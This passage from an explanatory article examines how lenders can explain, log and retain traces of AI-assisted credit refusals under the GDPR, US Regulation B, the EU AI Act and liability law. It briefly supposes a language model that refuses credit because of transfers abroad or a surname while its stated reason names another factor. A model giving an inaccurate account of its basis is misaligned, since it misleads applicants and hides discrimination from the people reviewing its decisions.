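For the opaque call, the lender can say which data and instructions the model received, and can replay the call with changed data. Suppose the model answers "unstable" in 47 of 50 replays of the recorded prompt, but in only 4 of 50 when the applicant's pay dates are changed to the same day each month. The lender can then tell her that the irregular pay dates made a large difference. That would probably satisfy the court's test, even though it doesn't explain how the network reached its answer. If the model wrote its own reason, the lender would need to check that reason in the same way.

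This depends on the lender having kept the prompt and on the model still being available when she asks. The GDPR doesn't directly require either.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal data. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a review *in camera*, meaning the judge sees the material but the public doesn't. EU law therefore doesn't allow an Austrian rule that normally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

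A judge might therefore read the full system prompt in the lender's trace, while the applicant gets a description of the prompt's criteria. This works only as well as the judge can understand what she receives, and with 3,000 lines of trace she may well need an expert.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to tell a consumer its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

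The regulation's official commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons for a points-based system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed. This example uses invented averages and the scorecard applicant from earlier, who scored 35 against a pass mark of 45.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
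|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 33 | −3 |
| Time in job | 20 | 16 | +4 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −2 | −13 |

The main reason in her case is the missed payment, and her income is a much smaller one. The lender must name factors it actually scored, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can read her points from a trace or recalculate them.

The language model assigns no points, so this method doesn't work for the opaque call. "Unstable income" is specific and is the condition that the refusal code applied. But if the model had actually reacted to regular transfers to a relative abroad, the notice would name the wrong factor and might hide discrimination. Replaying the call without the transfers would help to show whether they affected the result. The regulation makes no exception for models that nobody can interpret, so a lender that can't identify its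 principal reasons can't comply. This requirement is in the regulation itself and doesn't depend on the regulator's current guidance on algorithms.

American lenders must also generally keep a consumer's application, and other recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. That is over four times the AI Act's minimum. On a natural reading, "information used" would include the transactions the system fetched, so this older rule is more specific than Article 12 about some intermediate state. The American rule doesn't clearly cover the assembled prompt or the temperature.

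### Complete traces and personal data

Twelve months of bank transactions can reveal someone's illness, religion and relationships, and they include the names of the people she pays. A complete trace copies all this into another database, perhaps several times if each step logs its input. Under the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation*, a company may use only the personal data necessary for its purpose. It also mustn't keep the data in identifiable form longer than necessary. The AI Act doesn't override these rules, because as amended by the Omnibus it leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two specific provisions.

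The lender therefore can't justify keeping everything forever by saying it might be useful one day. It has a better case if it can connect each part of the trace to a question it is likely to face, such as which transactions the model received. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU was still negotiating changes to the GDPR in August 2026, so this may change.

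A person can also ask a company to delete her data, but the company may keep only what it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The lender can therefore keep the parts of the trace it needs during the six months in which it must retain its logs, or during a lawsuit. Courts can also order companies to keep data they would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs, including those from chats users had deleted. The ongoing requirement ended that September.

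One way to reduce the conflict is to keep different parts of the trace for different periods. The periods below are invented.

| Part of the trace | Kept for | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, versions, settings, links between steps | Five years | Engineers and auditors |
| Prompt, transactions, model's reply | One year | Named investigators, with a logged reason |
| Everything about a disputed decision | Until the dispute ends | Those handling the dispute |

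The last row works only if a complaint stops the automatic deletion. If no one complains within a year, the lender could still show which model and prompt template it used, but it could no longer replay the decision, which would hurt someone who discovers the problem late.

Removing names from the stored prompt is another common safeguard, but it can destroy evidence. If the model answered "unstable" partly because of the applicant's surname, a replay with "Customer 1" instead may produce "stable", and the investigator won't know whether the name mattered or the original answer was unusual. When a decision might be discriminatory, encrypting the original text is safer than editing it.

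Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the lender can keep the personal text in a separate file and put only a hash of it in the chain. It should add a long random number, called a salt, to the text before calculating the hash, and store the salt with the text. If the hash were calculated without a salt, someone who suspected that the text was a date of birth could hash every date in the past century, about 36,500 of them, and look for a match. Once the lender deletes the text and the salt, including any backups, the chain is still valid but the remaining hash is practically useless for guessing the text.

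### What authorities and courts can obtain

National authorities can ask a provider for the logs under its control. The Omnibus also gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, access to AI Act documentation through the national market surveillance authority. If necessary, the market surveillance authority must get the documentation from the provider or deployer. An equality authority could use this access to compare the refusals of many applicants, which no single applicant can do.

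The public will usually see much less. When the AI Office makes a decision against a company, it has to publish the parties' names, the main content and any penalty, while respecting confidential information. Redaction is reasonable for bank transactions and security flaws, but the July 2026 investigation showed that it matters who does the redacting. A redacted report should mark and explain each removal, and someone independent of the company should be able to read the original.

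Some arguments for recording provenance also rely on the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those arguments need another legal basis.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A manufacturer might therefore keep a good trace for its own defence. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss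 of data, but it wouldn't help someone whose only harm was being refused a loan.
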